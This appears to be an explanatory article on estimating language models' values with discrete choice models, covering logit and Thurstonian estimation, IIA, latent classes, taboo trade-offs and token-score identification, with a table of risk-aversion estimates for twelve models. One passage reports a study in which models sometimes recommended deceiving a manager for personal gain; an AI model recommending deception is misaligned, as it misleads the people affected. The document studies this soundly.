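# Estimating Language Model Values with Discrete Choice Models of Dilemmas

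## What does it mean to estimate a language model's values from its choices?

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how people pick one option from a short list, such as a bus or a car, or one of several medical treatments. Economists fit them to records of choices to work out what the choosers care about, and how much. In the past few years, researchers have fitted the same models to the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually give the language model dilemmas, in which each option serves some values at the expense of others. They want to learn how much of one value the language model gives up for more of another.

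Interest in language models' values comes in large part from people now letting models make decisions about money, work and advice, when nobody can spell out in advance how to settle every conflict that will come up. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) therefore ask how a model chooses by default when its instructions leave the matter open.

### From one answer to a trade-off rate

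Suppose a rescue coordinator in a flood asks a language model what to do. Option A is to lie to the residents of a street so that they evacuate, and five people survive. Option B is to tell them the truth, and three survive. The model answers "A", which is consistent with many sets of values. Perhaps the model treats a lie as less bad than two deaths, or gives lying no weight at all. Perhaps it picked A because A came first, and would have picked B on a second try.

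Now suppose a researcher writes several hundred versions of the dilemma, varying how many people each option saves, whether it involves a lie, who hears the lie and which option comes first. To use invented figures, say the model chooses the lie 10 per cent of the time when lying saves one extra person, 50 per cent when it saves four and 90 per cent when it saves seven. The model is indifferent at four extra lives, so its trade-off rate, the amount of one attribute that exactly offsets one unit of another, is four lives per lie. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent separately shows how decisive the choices are. A model that went only from 45 to 55 per cent over the same range would have the same trade-off rate but be close to indifferent throughout.

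The features have to vary independently. If the lie were always the first option, it would be impossible to tell a tolerance for lying from a habit of picking the first option, however many answers the model gave.

An attribute is any feature of an option the researcher varies, here the number of people saved and the presence of a lie. Utility is a number the analyst assigns to each option so that options chosen more often have higher numbers. In the flood example, it might be *b* times the number of people saved, minus *c* if the option involves a lie. The two options then have equal utility when lying saves *c*/*b* extra people. This doesn't require the language model to compute a utility internally or to feel one. Choices show only differences in utility. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two judges can make identical choices even if one likes every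 item and the other dislikes them all.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) built dilemmas of this kind. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake costs the user a raise, which varies from $1,000 to $100,000. The models, mostly open ones from 2025, favoured honesty in about 80 per cent of cases when they had to answer at once, and the probability of the honest answer tended to fall as its cost rose. The study aimed to explain deception, not to estimate a price for honesty, but such an estimate needs costs that vary in this way.

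### Stated, revealed and forced choices

Economists separate stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices that have real consequences for the people making them. Researchers who study language models use these terms more loosely. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) treats a model's answer to a general question as its stated preference and its choice in a concrete, detailed scenario as its revealed preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that a detailed trolley problem is still hypothetical, since the model has no reason to think it controls a trolley. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out whichever of two tasks they picked.

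Under this stricter usage, which economists share, most dilemma studies collect stated preferences, however vivid the scenario. The data can still be useful. Economists also fit choice models to hypothetical choices, but they then have to ask how well the results carry over to real ones.

Most of the studies also use forced choice, which means the model must pick one of the listed options and cannot answer "neither" or "equal". A practical reason is to discourage refusals. In the first trials for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models frequently refused to engage with dilemmas about self-driving cars. But forced choice also hides indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values in the abstract and let them reply "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between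 48 and 100 per cent of replies were neutral in this way, and forced choice would have recorded all of them as preferences.

### How a language model produces a choice

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When it is given a dilemma and told to reply with only A or B, it computes a token score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

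The probability of choosing "A" over "B" depends on the gap between their scores. Ignoring the probability that goes to other tokens, a gap of one point in favour of A gives it odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance. Temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is, divides the gap before it is converted to a probability. The same scores give A an 88 per cent chance at a temperature of 0.5 and a 62 per cent chance at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the higher-scoring token approaches 100 per cent.

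Researchers get these probabilities in two ways. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its internal computation, so Buchanan and Foster read the scores of such models directly, from a single run. For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they asked the same question repeatedly and counted the answers, as one would with human subjects. Counting is less precise, since a hundred answers give an estimate of a 73 per cent probability only to within about nine percentage points either way. A hundred answers are also too few to distinguish 99.9 per cent from 99.99 per cent, although the score gaps behind those two figures differ by 2.3 points, more than twice the gap in the example above.

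Reading scores has its own difficulty because the first token is not always the answer. For example, a reply may open with "Although" before stating a choice. *My Answer Is C* (2024), which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites, reports in its subtitle that first-token probabilities do not match the text answers of instruction-tuned models.

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and the probability of "A" then depends on the particular reasoning they generate. Yuan and colleagues tested models on their dilemmas once by forcing an immediate A or B and once after written reasoning, and the models were significantly more likely to choose honesty after reasoning. When the team sampled five separate deliberations for the same scenario, recommendations to deceive often changed to honesty, while recommendations to be honest mostly stayed the same. A trade-off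 rate estimated from a model's immediate answers may therefore differ from the same model's rate after reasoning.

### From crimes to commuters and back to morals

Choice modelling dealt with moral judgement almost from the start. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone (1927) gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if necessary. He assumed that the apparent seriousness of an offence varies from one judgement to the next around a fixed average, following a normal distribution. The share of students who call one offence worse than another then measures the distance between the two averages, so a 90–10 split implies a larger distance than a 55–45 split.

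Thurstone's scale predicted that 83 per cent of the students would judge seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did. But the scale, which pooled all the comparisons, ranked rape as the worst offence, even though 56 per cent of the students rated homicide worse when they compared the two directly. Thurstone also conceded that his data did not fit the theory well. The theory describes one judge who answers the same list hundreds of times, while his data came from 266 judges who each answered once. A researcher can run the experiment the theory describes by giving a language model the same list hundreds of times.

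The psychologist Duncan Luce started from an axiom instead. Luce's choice axiom (1959) implies that the odds between two options stay the same whichever other options are available, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In 1974, the economist Daniel McFadden connected such models to the theory of consumer choice. In a random utility model, the chooser picks the option with the highest utility, which is the sum of a systematic part that depends on the option's attributes and a random part. When the random parts follow the skewed Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit model, whose choice probabilities have the same exponential form as the rule that converts token scores into probabilities.

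The random part of a discrete choice model can represent either randomness in the chooser or factors the analyst does not know. Psychologists in Thurstone's line took the first view, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper for McFadden's Nobel prize. McFadden took the second, treating the chooser as consistent. Both interpretations can apply to language models. Sampling at a positive temperature makes a language model's choices random. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) instead fits a logit model to answers at temperature zero, where hardly any of that randomness remains, because it takes the random part to represent unobserved differences among its 240 dilemmas. A reader who compares estimates across studies needs to know which interpretation each study uses.

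Marketing researchers came to a similar method, conjoint analysis, by a different route. It goes back to a 1964 essay by Luce and the statistician John Tukey. Researchers show buyers product descriptions whose attributes vary according to an experimental plan, and infer from the responses how much buyers value each attribute. Green, Krieger and Wind call it marketers' favourite way to learn how buyers make trade-offs in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (2001). Political scientists also use it, for instance by asking people to choose between two imaginary candidates. They often report average marginal component effects (AMCEs), the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes.

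The best-known moral application is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Its 2018 results drew on 40 million decisions. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) described the site's twenty characters by abstract features such as "old" or "doctor" and gave each feature a weight. They then used a logit rule to convert the difference in weighted value between the two outcomes into a probability of choosing each one. They fitted the weights to each visitor's first eight choices and used them to predict the other five; accuracy improved as they added more visitors to the data. People also took longer over scenarios where the fitted model gave probabilities near 50–50, which is some evidence that the weights reflect how hard people find the choice.

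However, discrete choice models may not suit moral choices. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* and warn that people often settle moral questions by rules of thumb, emotion or duty. Someone who would never lie, whatever the stakes, has no trade-off rate between lying and saving lives, but a logit model may still produce an estimate of one, depending on the dilemmas in the sample.

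### Three claims about the weights

Inferring what a language model values from a table of fitted weights involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest interpretation is that the weights are a few numbers that reproduce the pattern of the model's answers. Researchers test this by fitting the weights to some of the answers and predicting the rest, as Kim and colleagues did for people.

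A stronger claim is that the weights are stable, meaning that the estimates stay roughly the same when the options are reordered, the menu is longer or the story is different. Weights can predict choices well without being stable. The models in Buchanan and Foster's investment study ranked assets consistently, but moving an option within the menu, or adding a third asset that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured one asset over another. Such shifts can leave a ranking intact, but they change the trade-off rates unless all the strengths change by the same factor.

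The claim that matters most for delegation is that the weights guide what the model does when it acts. McFadden's work on commuters shows how such a claim can be tested. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, his team surveyed travellers, fitted a choice model and forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. But McFadden acknowledged in Access Magazine that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. The accurate total therefore did not show that every weight in the model was right. For a language model, answering A or B to a dilemma is closer to answering the survey, and carrying out a task is the equivalent of boarding the train.

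A questionnaire about values settles none of the three claims. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard instrument in psychology, respondents rate how closely they resemble the people in forty short portraits. They never have to trade one value against another. A model can give the highest rating to both honesty and protecting life, but this doesn't show how many lives it would give up to avoid a lie, so the ratings provide no weights for summarising its choices.

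The ratings also change with the wording of the prompt. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the questionnaire and a large set of everyday scenarios, with five wordings of each prompt. Across wordings, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 per cent of their average, and choices in the scenarios by 2.5 per cent. The ratings also did not predict the choices well. The average correlation across ten values was 0.32, a little below the 0.41 for the study's human participants.

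A disagreement between a model's ratings and its scenario choices does not by itself show that the ratings are false and the choices true. Earlier research reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how one elicits them, and Mahajan and colleagues show how much the answer format alone can change the result. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, the rank correlation between abstract comparisons of values and choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values well. Even a high correlation between a questionnaire and a set of dilemmas would only compare two kinds of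 written answer, and would not show what the model does in a real task.

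## How does a random utility model turn choices into trade-off rates?

In a random utility model, the systematic part of an option's utility is usually a weighted sum of its attributes. For the flood dilemmas it could be

V = *b* × (number of people saved) + *c* × (1 if the option is honest, 0 if it is a lie).

Suppose a language model's answers follow this formula with the invented weights *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 1.2. An honest option that saves one person has a systematic utility of 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6, and a lie that saves five has 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. The model would lie every time if utility had no random part, but with one, it chooses the honest option whenever that option's random part exceeds the lie's by more than 0.4.

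The trade-off rate is the weight on lying divided by the weight on each person saved, 1.2/0.4, or three extra people per lie. If the honest option saves one person, the two options are equally likely when lying saves four.

### From utilities to probabilities

How often the honest option is chosen depends on how the random parts are distributed. In the logit model, they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. In its standard form, the probability that a draw falls below *t* is exp(−exp(−*t*)).

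Let *d* be V(honest) − V(lie), which is −0.4 in the example. Hold the honest option's random part at some value *t*. The honest option wins if the lie's random part is below *t* + *d*, which has probability exp(−exp(−*t* − *d*)). The overall probability is the average of this expression over all values of *t*, each weighted by its Gumbel density, exp(−*t*) × exp(−exp(−*t*)). Substituting *s* = exp(−*t*) reduces the average to the integral of exp(−*s*(1 + exp(−*d*))) from zero to infinity, and so

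P(honest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)) = exp(V(honest)) / [exp(V(honest)) + exp(V(lie))].

For *d* = −0.4 this is 40 per cent. The probability of choosing honesty rises to 69 per cent if the lie saves two people and falls to 17 per cent if it saves eight. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each option. Train (2010), in *Logit*, attributes the model's popularity to this short formula, since most other distributions require a computer to approximate an integral. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, prefers the name "independent Gumbel model", partly because "logit" already refers to more than one function.

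### Estimating the weights

A researcher starts with the answers and has to work back to the weights. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the weights that make the observed answers most probable. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the formula gives to the option the language model actually picked in answer *i*, the likelihood is the product of all the *p*ᵢ. Computers maximise its logarithm, which is a sum:

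log L(*b*, *c*) = Σ log *p*ᵢ.

Suppose the language model answers two dilemmas 100 times each. It chooses honesty 69 times when the lie saves one extra person and 17 times when the lie saves seven extra people. Three candidate pairs of weights compare as follows.

| *b* | *c* | Trade-off rate | Predicted honesty, 1 extra person | Predicted honesty, 7 extra people | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
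| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 | 69% | 17% | −107.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 60% | 31% | −114.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 5 | 83% | 31% | −118.7 |

The weights in the top row make the answers most probable. Those in the middle row have the right ratio but predict choices that are too close to even, and those in the bottom row overvalue honesty. The log-likelihood is highest at about *b* = 0.398 and *c* = 1.198, a rate of 3.0 people per lie. Because this model's log-likelihood is concave, a computer can start from any weights and find the maximum by increasing the log-likelihood step by step, without getting stuck at a lower peak.

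With two hundred answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate still runs from about 2.2 to 3.8 people. The ratio *c*/*b* is also unstable when *b* is close to zero, as it is for a model that barely responds to the number of people saved. A slight change in the data can then move the ratio from a large positive number to a large negative one.

### Scoring whole outcomes

Some studies leave out attributes and estimate one score, μ, for each complete outcome, such as "a lie that saves five". The Bradley–Terry model does this with the logit formula:

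P(A over B) = exp(μ(A)) / [exp(μ(A)) + exp(μ(B))].

A Thurstonian model draws the utilities from normal distributions instead, which gives

P(A over B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ²(A) + σ²(B)] ),

where σ² is the variance of each outcome's utility and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The simplest versions set the denominator to one. Cattelan fits such a version to the preferences of 303 Viennese students, who compared six universities in pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so she sets Stockholm's to zero. London then scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, and the chance that a student prefers London to Paris is Φ(0.421), or 66 per cent.

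We can get a trade-off rate from these scores only by relating them to attributes of the outcomes. One way is to find two outcomes with the same score. If "honest, one saved" and "lie, four saved" have the same score, then saving three more people offsets the lie.

Choosing Gumbel or normal random parts changes the size of the scores but rarely matters for a trade-off rate. According to the formula in *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the variance of a standard Gumbel variable is π²/6, or about 1.64, compared with 1 for a standard normal variable. Once the spreads match, the probability of choosing honesty in the running example is 41 per cent under the normal model and 40 per cent under the logit. The gap is larger in lopsided choices. When the utilities are six units apart, the worse option wins about once in 400 tries under the logit and about once in 2,000 under the normal model. This difference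 matters for language models that give nearly the same answer every time.

Both models also impose a form of transitivity. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that when the random parts are independent and identically distributed, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. They also prove that no model with a concave log-likelihood can represent a cycle, in which C usually beats A instead. If a language model's choices form a cycle, the fit will still produce a ranking, so a researcher has to look for cycles in the raw answers.

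### The red bus and the blue bus

The logit's convenience comes with the assumption of IIA, that a third option leaves the odds between two others unchanged. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, writes it as

P(*x* from {*x*, *y*}) / P(*y* from {*x*, *y*}) = P(*x* from *B*) / P(*y* from *B*),

where *B* is any menu that includes both *x* and *y*. In the logit formula the denominators cancel, so the odds are always exp(V(*x*) − V(*y*)), whatever else is on the menu.

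In the standard counterexample to IIA, half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its color. IIA keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the logit predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. But a bus in a new color gives drivers no reason to switch, so we would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the economist Gerard Debreu was the first to raise this problem, in a 1960 review of Luce's book.

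The same thing can happen in a dilemma. If we add a second lie to the running example, worded differently but also saving five people, the logit predicts that the share of honest choices will fall from 40 to 25 per cent. But if the language model treats the two lies as the same option, that share should stay at 40 per cent, with 30 per cent for each lie.

When IIA holds, a researcher can estimate weights from pairs and predict choices from longer menus. Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed testing it by fitting the model once to the full menu and once to a subset of the options, since the two sets of weights should agree. Betancourt points out that answers from a single menu can't show how options substitute for one another, so a study that always offers the same options can't test IIA. Testing is particularly important for language models because an extra option changes the prompt and the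 model recomputes all its token scores, so nothing in the mechanism keeps the odds between the original options fixed. In Buchanan and Foster's study, adding a plainly worse third asset changed those odds.

Several models drop the assumption by letting the random parts of similar options be correlated. The nested logit groups the two buses, so any unobserved factor that makes a commuter like one bus also makes them like the other. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, allow the correlation by using normally distributed random parts.

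### When the weights vary

A plain logit also assumes that every answer comes from the same utility weights. This is doubtful for a group of people, and can be for a single language model, because its utility weights may vary with the story, the instructions or the sampled chain of reasoning.

A latent class model assumes a small number of hidden types, each with its own weights, and estimates those weights and the share of each type. In the flood example, suppose *b* is always 0.4, but *c* is zero in half of the language model's runs and 2.4 in the other half. The trade-off rate is then zero in half of the runs and six people in the other half, so the average of three does not match the rate in any run.

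A mixed logit replaces the types with a continuous distribution. Each answer uses weights drawn at random from, say, a normal distribution, and the probability of choosing honesty is the logit probability averaged over that distribution. The researcher estimates the mean and spread of each weight. McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, show that models of this family can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, under mild conditions. In practice, this flexibility depends on which functions of the attributes the researcher includes, so a mixed logit with only a weighted sum of two attributes can still be badly wrong.

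Varying weights also relax IIA. The 40 per cent of answers that are honest might come from runs in which the model puts almost all its weight on honesty, and the 60 per cent that are lies from runs in which it puts almost all its weight on numbers. Adding a second lie to the options would then take answers from the first lie and leave honesty at 40 per cent, as common sense suggests. IIA holds within each type of run but not for the runs combined.

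A random utility model can let only the decisiveness of the choices vary. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) does this when training language models on people's comparisons of two replies. The usual training formula is a logit with one fixed sensitivity to differences in quality. *MixDPO* instead draws the sensitivity from a distribution, so a faint preference need not count as much as a strong one.

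A pooled estimate can hide large differences between people. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, asked 708 people in the Netherlands to choose between health insurance policies that differed in patient deaths and monthly premiums. With one set of weights for everybody, their preferred model gave a value of €0.57 a month per person for saving 1,000 lives. With three latent classes, the values were €0.17, €0.43 and €2.98.

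### Choosing the dilemmas

No estimation method can make up for dilemmas that vary too little. If every lie in a study saves exactly four extra people, we can estimate only the difference in utility between lying and honesty when four extra lives are at stake. A language model would choose honesty 40 per cent of the time if *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 1.2, but also if *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0, or *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.6. The implied trade-off rates are three people, zero and 3.6. When attributes are correlated less strongly, the rates can be estimated, but with wide margins of error.

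The simplest remedy is a full factorial design, which uses every combination of attribute levels equally often. In *Taboo trade-off aversion* (2018), Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues used one to ask 99 Dutch car commuters about road investment plans. Each plan would raise or lower the annual car tax by €300, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. Four attributes with two levels each make 16 plans, and every respondent voted on all of them. Keeping the attributes independent meant including some odd combinations, such as a plan with fewer serious injuries but more deaths.

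The number of questions in a full factorial design, which includes every combination of levels, grows quickly. Smeele and colleagues compared two policies on only two attributes with seven levels each, which gave 2,401 possible questions. They selected 42 and gave each respondent 14. A language model can answer thousands of questions, so drawing the levels independently at random is often good enough. Selecting questions carefully is still useful when each answer requires long and expensive reasoning.

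D-optimal selection picks the questions that make the joint margin of error of all the weights as small as possible. It does this by maximising the determinant of the information matrix, though designers often settle for a good approximation, called a D-efficient design. An answer adds more information when the attributes of the two options differ widely. It also adds more when the outcome is uncertain, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). But wide differences make answers predictable. For a logit with two weights like those in the example, the best compromise is to use questions where the predicted chance of choosing honesty is about 82 per cent for half of them and about 18 per cent for the other half. Finding those questions requires a guess at the weights, usually from a pilot study.

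In the flood example, the 18 per cent point is a lie that saves about seven more people than the honest option. The 82 per cent point is a lie that saves about one person fewer, so the honest option is better on both attributes and there is no dilemma. The logit still predicts that the lie will be chosen about one time in six, although a chooser who cares about both attributes and reads the question should almost never pick it. Including many such pairs makes choices look more decisive than they are in real dilemmas and can distort the weights, so designers usually exclude them or set a few aside to check that the respondent is paying attention.

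Chorus and colleagues kept their two one-sided questions. When a plan cut taxes, travel time, injuries and deaths all together, 98 per cent of respondents supported it, while the plain logit predicted 92 per cent. The team found no significant difference in randomness between these two questions and the other fourteen, so keeping them probably did little harm.

### When the chooser follows a rule

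Every formula so far assumes that values compensate for one another, so that saving enough extra lives can always make up for a lie. A lexicographic chooser instead compares the options on its most important attribute and looks at the next one only to break a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

A language model that never lies will choose honesty in every dilemma. The likelihood then keeps rising as *c* grows, so no finite weight is best. Cattelan describes the same problem in sport, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite score. Statisticians can force a finite estimate by penalising large values, but the estimate then depends as much on the penalty as on the data. The answers establish only a lower bound on the rate. If no lie in the study saves more than seven extra people, any rate above seven people per lie fits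 perfectly. If the model instead puts lives first and uses honesty only to break ties, any positive rate below one person per lie fits perfectly, because people come in whole numbers.

These cases are fairly easy to spot because the answers never vary, but switching between rules is harder to detect. Suppose a language model follows "never lie" in 40 per cent of its runs and "save the most people, and be honest if it makes no difference" in the other 60 per cent. A researcher gives it five dilemmas, in which lying saves two fewer people than honesty, the same number, or two, four or six more. The model chooses honesty every time in the first two dilemmas and 40 per cent of the time in each of the rest. A logit fitted to equal numbers of answers from all five gives *b* ≈ 0.49 and *c* ≈ 1.81, which implies a plausible rate of 3.7 people per lie, even though the model never weighs lives against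 honesty in any run.

Comparing predicted and observed shares at each stake reveals this problem. The fitted formula predicts that the share choosing honesty falls from 70 per cent when the lie saves two extra people to 24 per cent when it saves six, but the observed share is flat. The rate comes entirely from the two dilemmas in which the lie saves no extra people. Without them, the best estimate of *b* is zero and there is no rate to report.

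People often do something between weighing pros and cons and obeying a rule. Psychologists call a trade-off taboo when it exchanges something people hold sacred, such as human life, for something ordinary, such as money. The taboo covers accepting deaths to save money but not paying to save lives, which is admirable. Chorus and colleagues represent this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the weighted sum whenever a plan lowers taxes or travel time while increasing injuries or deaths. Their respondents can still accept such a plan if its benefits outweigh both the penalty and the harm itself.

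Leaving the penalty out of the model raises the estimated value of avoiding a death. In the plain logit, the published weights imply that avoiding one road death a year was worth about €48 a year in tax to each car owner. With the penalty included, the figure is about €39. The plain logit has no separate term for aversion to the exchange, so that aversion shows up as a larger weight on deaths and a smaller weight on money.

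The evidence for the penalty in this experiment is modest. The estimate was −0.44 with a standard error of 0.23, just short of significance on a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and including the penalty hardly improved the model's fit. The team had wanted to estimate a separate penalty for each of the four taboo exchanges, which worked with 9,600 simulated choices but not with the 1,584 real ones. A mixed logit gave an average penalty of −0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.53. If the penalties were normally distributed, as the model assumes, about a third of the respondents would have liked taboo exchanges, but this result is more likely due to that assumption than to the respondents' morals.

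The correction was much larger in the insurance experiment. Using a plain weighted sum, Smeele and colleagues estimated the value of saving 1,000 lives at €1.98 a month, about three and a half times the €0.57 from the model with penalties. Respondents would pay a further €20 a month to avoid a policy that cut premiums at the cost of lives. The penalties significantly improved the fit, though neither model explained much of the variation in choices.

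People could also produce that result without feeling any taboo, if they notice which policy saves more lives but pay little attention to how many lives are at stake. Each question offered a choice between fewer deaths and a lower premium, so a taboo penalty amounts to a fixed bonus for whichever policy saves more lives, and this inattention would produce the same bonus. In a second experiment, about organ transplants, 691 respondents showed no significant penalty on average.

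Even a large taboo penalty is finite, so a big enough benefit can outweigh it, and the penalty therefore represents reluctance rather than absolute refusal. If a language model refuses at every stake in the study, researchers can still report only a lower bound on the penalty. They would have to ask about larger stakes to raise that bound or to find a stake at which the model stops refusing.

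## What can be identified when the chooser is a language model?

Economists say a quantity is identified when enough data of the same kind would narrow it down to a single value. Some quantities stay unidentified however many answers a researcher collects, because two choosers that differ in that quantity would give the same answers equally often. A language model's choices can usually identify a trade-off rate but often not the size of the separate weights. What can be identified depends on where the randomness in the answers comes from, which is partly known in advance because the rule that turns token scores into a choice is public.

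### Sampling a token as a logit choice

Let *u*ᵢ be the score of token *i* and τ the temperature. The program picks token *i* with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster prove that a chooser who always takes the option with the highest utility

Uᵢ = *u*ᵢ + τεᵢ

would pick each token with exactly these probabilities, provided the εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. The proof is the integral from the previous section, with the utility difference divided by τ. Sampling a token is therefore mathematically a logit choice, with the token score as systematic utility and the temperature as the size of the noise. This also connects two uses of the word "logit". At a temperature of 1, the gap between two raw scores, the logits of *The Token Not Taken* (2026), is the logarithm of the odds between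 the two tokens, which statisticians call a logit.

The theorem doesn't make the scores a measure of value, because it covers every token a language model produces. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, "Paris" gets the highest score and so has the highest utility in this sense, although the question has nothing to do with values. Any list of positive probabilities fits the formula if we take their logarithms as utilities. To give the scores an economic meaning, Buchanan and Foster have to add an assumption,

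*u*ᵢ(*x*) = κVᵢ(*x*) + ζ(*x*),

where *x* is the prompt, Vᵢ is the value of the option with label *i*, κ is a positive scale that stays the same from prompt to prompt, and ζ is a constant that all tokens in the prompt share and that cancels out of any comparison.

The assumption fails if the score for "A" also depends on the letter itself or its place in the list. Suppose the first option in the flood example gets a bonus of 0.5. If the lie comes first, the honest option scores 0.9 below it and is chosen 29 per cent of the time. Swapping the order puts the honest option 0.1 above the lie and raises its share to 52 per cent. Averaging the two gaps, −0.9 and 0.1, gives the correct −0.4. Buchanan and Foster needed this correction because most of their models strongly favoured one label even when both options were the same portfolio.

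Averaging over the two orders of the options removes only a constant bonus for position. If a model scores an option lower because its description contains the word "lie", and would not if the same act were described in gentler words, the estimated weight on honesty will include this effect of wording.

A model may also put some probability on tokens that aren't answers. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two labels, even after Buchanan and Foster counted every variant of each letter, uppercase or lowercase, with or without a leading space. The estimates for that model describe how it chooses when it does answer.

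### The scale problem

With *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 1.2, the language model in the running example chooses honesty 40 per cent of the time when lying would save four extra people. If we double both weights, the trade-off rate is still three people per lie, but the share of honest answers falls to 31 per cent. Halving the temperature has the same effect. Sampled choices depend only on κ/τ, so a researcher who doesn't know the temperature cannot tell a model with larger weights from one with less noise.

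Providers don't always reveal the temperature or let users set it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) set it to 1 for three closed models wherever the provider accepted the setting, and noted that the providers do not disclose all their sampling settings.

Raw coefficients are therefore a poor basis for comparing models. A second model with *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6 has a weight on honesty a third larger than the first model's, yet it gives up honesty for two people instead of three. The ratio *c*/*b* captures this difference correctly because the scale multiplies both weights and cancels.

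### Two estimators and twelve models

Buchanan and Foster estimated a ratio and a scale for each of twelve models, all of which answered without reasoning first. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return μ, between 2 and 18 per cent, and their standard deviation σ, between 10 and 55 per cent. They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ².

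Here β is a trade-off rate. It is the number of percentage points of expected return that a model gives up to reduce R, the average squared return, by one unit. A model with β = 0 chooses by expected return alone, and one with a positive β is risk-averse.

For the seven open-weight models, they measured the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" on 680 pairs of portfolios, each shown in both orders, and corrected it for position. An ordinary linear regression of the corrected gap on the differences in μ and R gives two slopes, κ and −κβ. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β. The temperature doesn't affect this estimate, because the program applies it only after computing the scores.

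For the five closed models, they collected 20 replies to each of 800 prompts, which covered 400 pairs in both orders. They then fitted a logit by maximum likelihood, with slopes κ/τ and −κβ/τ, where τ is the temperature. The second slope divided by the first is −β, so β can be identified at any fixed temperature. The temperature was known to be 1, so the first slope equals κ.

| Model | Data | Scale κ | Risk aversion β |
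|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token scores | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Token scores | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Token scores | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Token scores | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Sampled choices | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Token scores | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o | Sampled choices | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Sampled choices | 0.393 | 0.004 |
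| GPT-4o mini | Sampled choices | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Token scores | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Sampled choices | 1.044 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Token scores | 1.482 | 0.004 |

All twelve models were risk-averse. Suppose a model chooses between a cautious portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 and a bold one with a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 35. The bold portfolio adds 7 points of return and 1,244 units of R, so the model should prefer it if β is below 7/1,244, or about 0.0056. The fitted formula gives Qwen 3 8B a 73 per cent chance of choosing the bold portfolio and Ministral 3 a 33 per cent chance. Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 70B have nearly equal risk aversion, but their chances are 90 and 54 per cent because their scales differ by a factor of nine.

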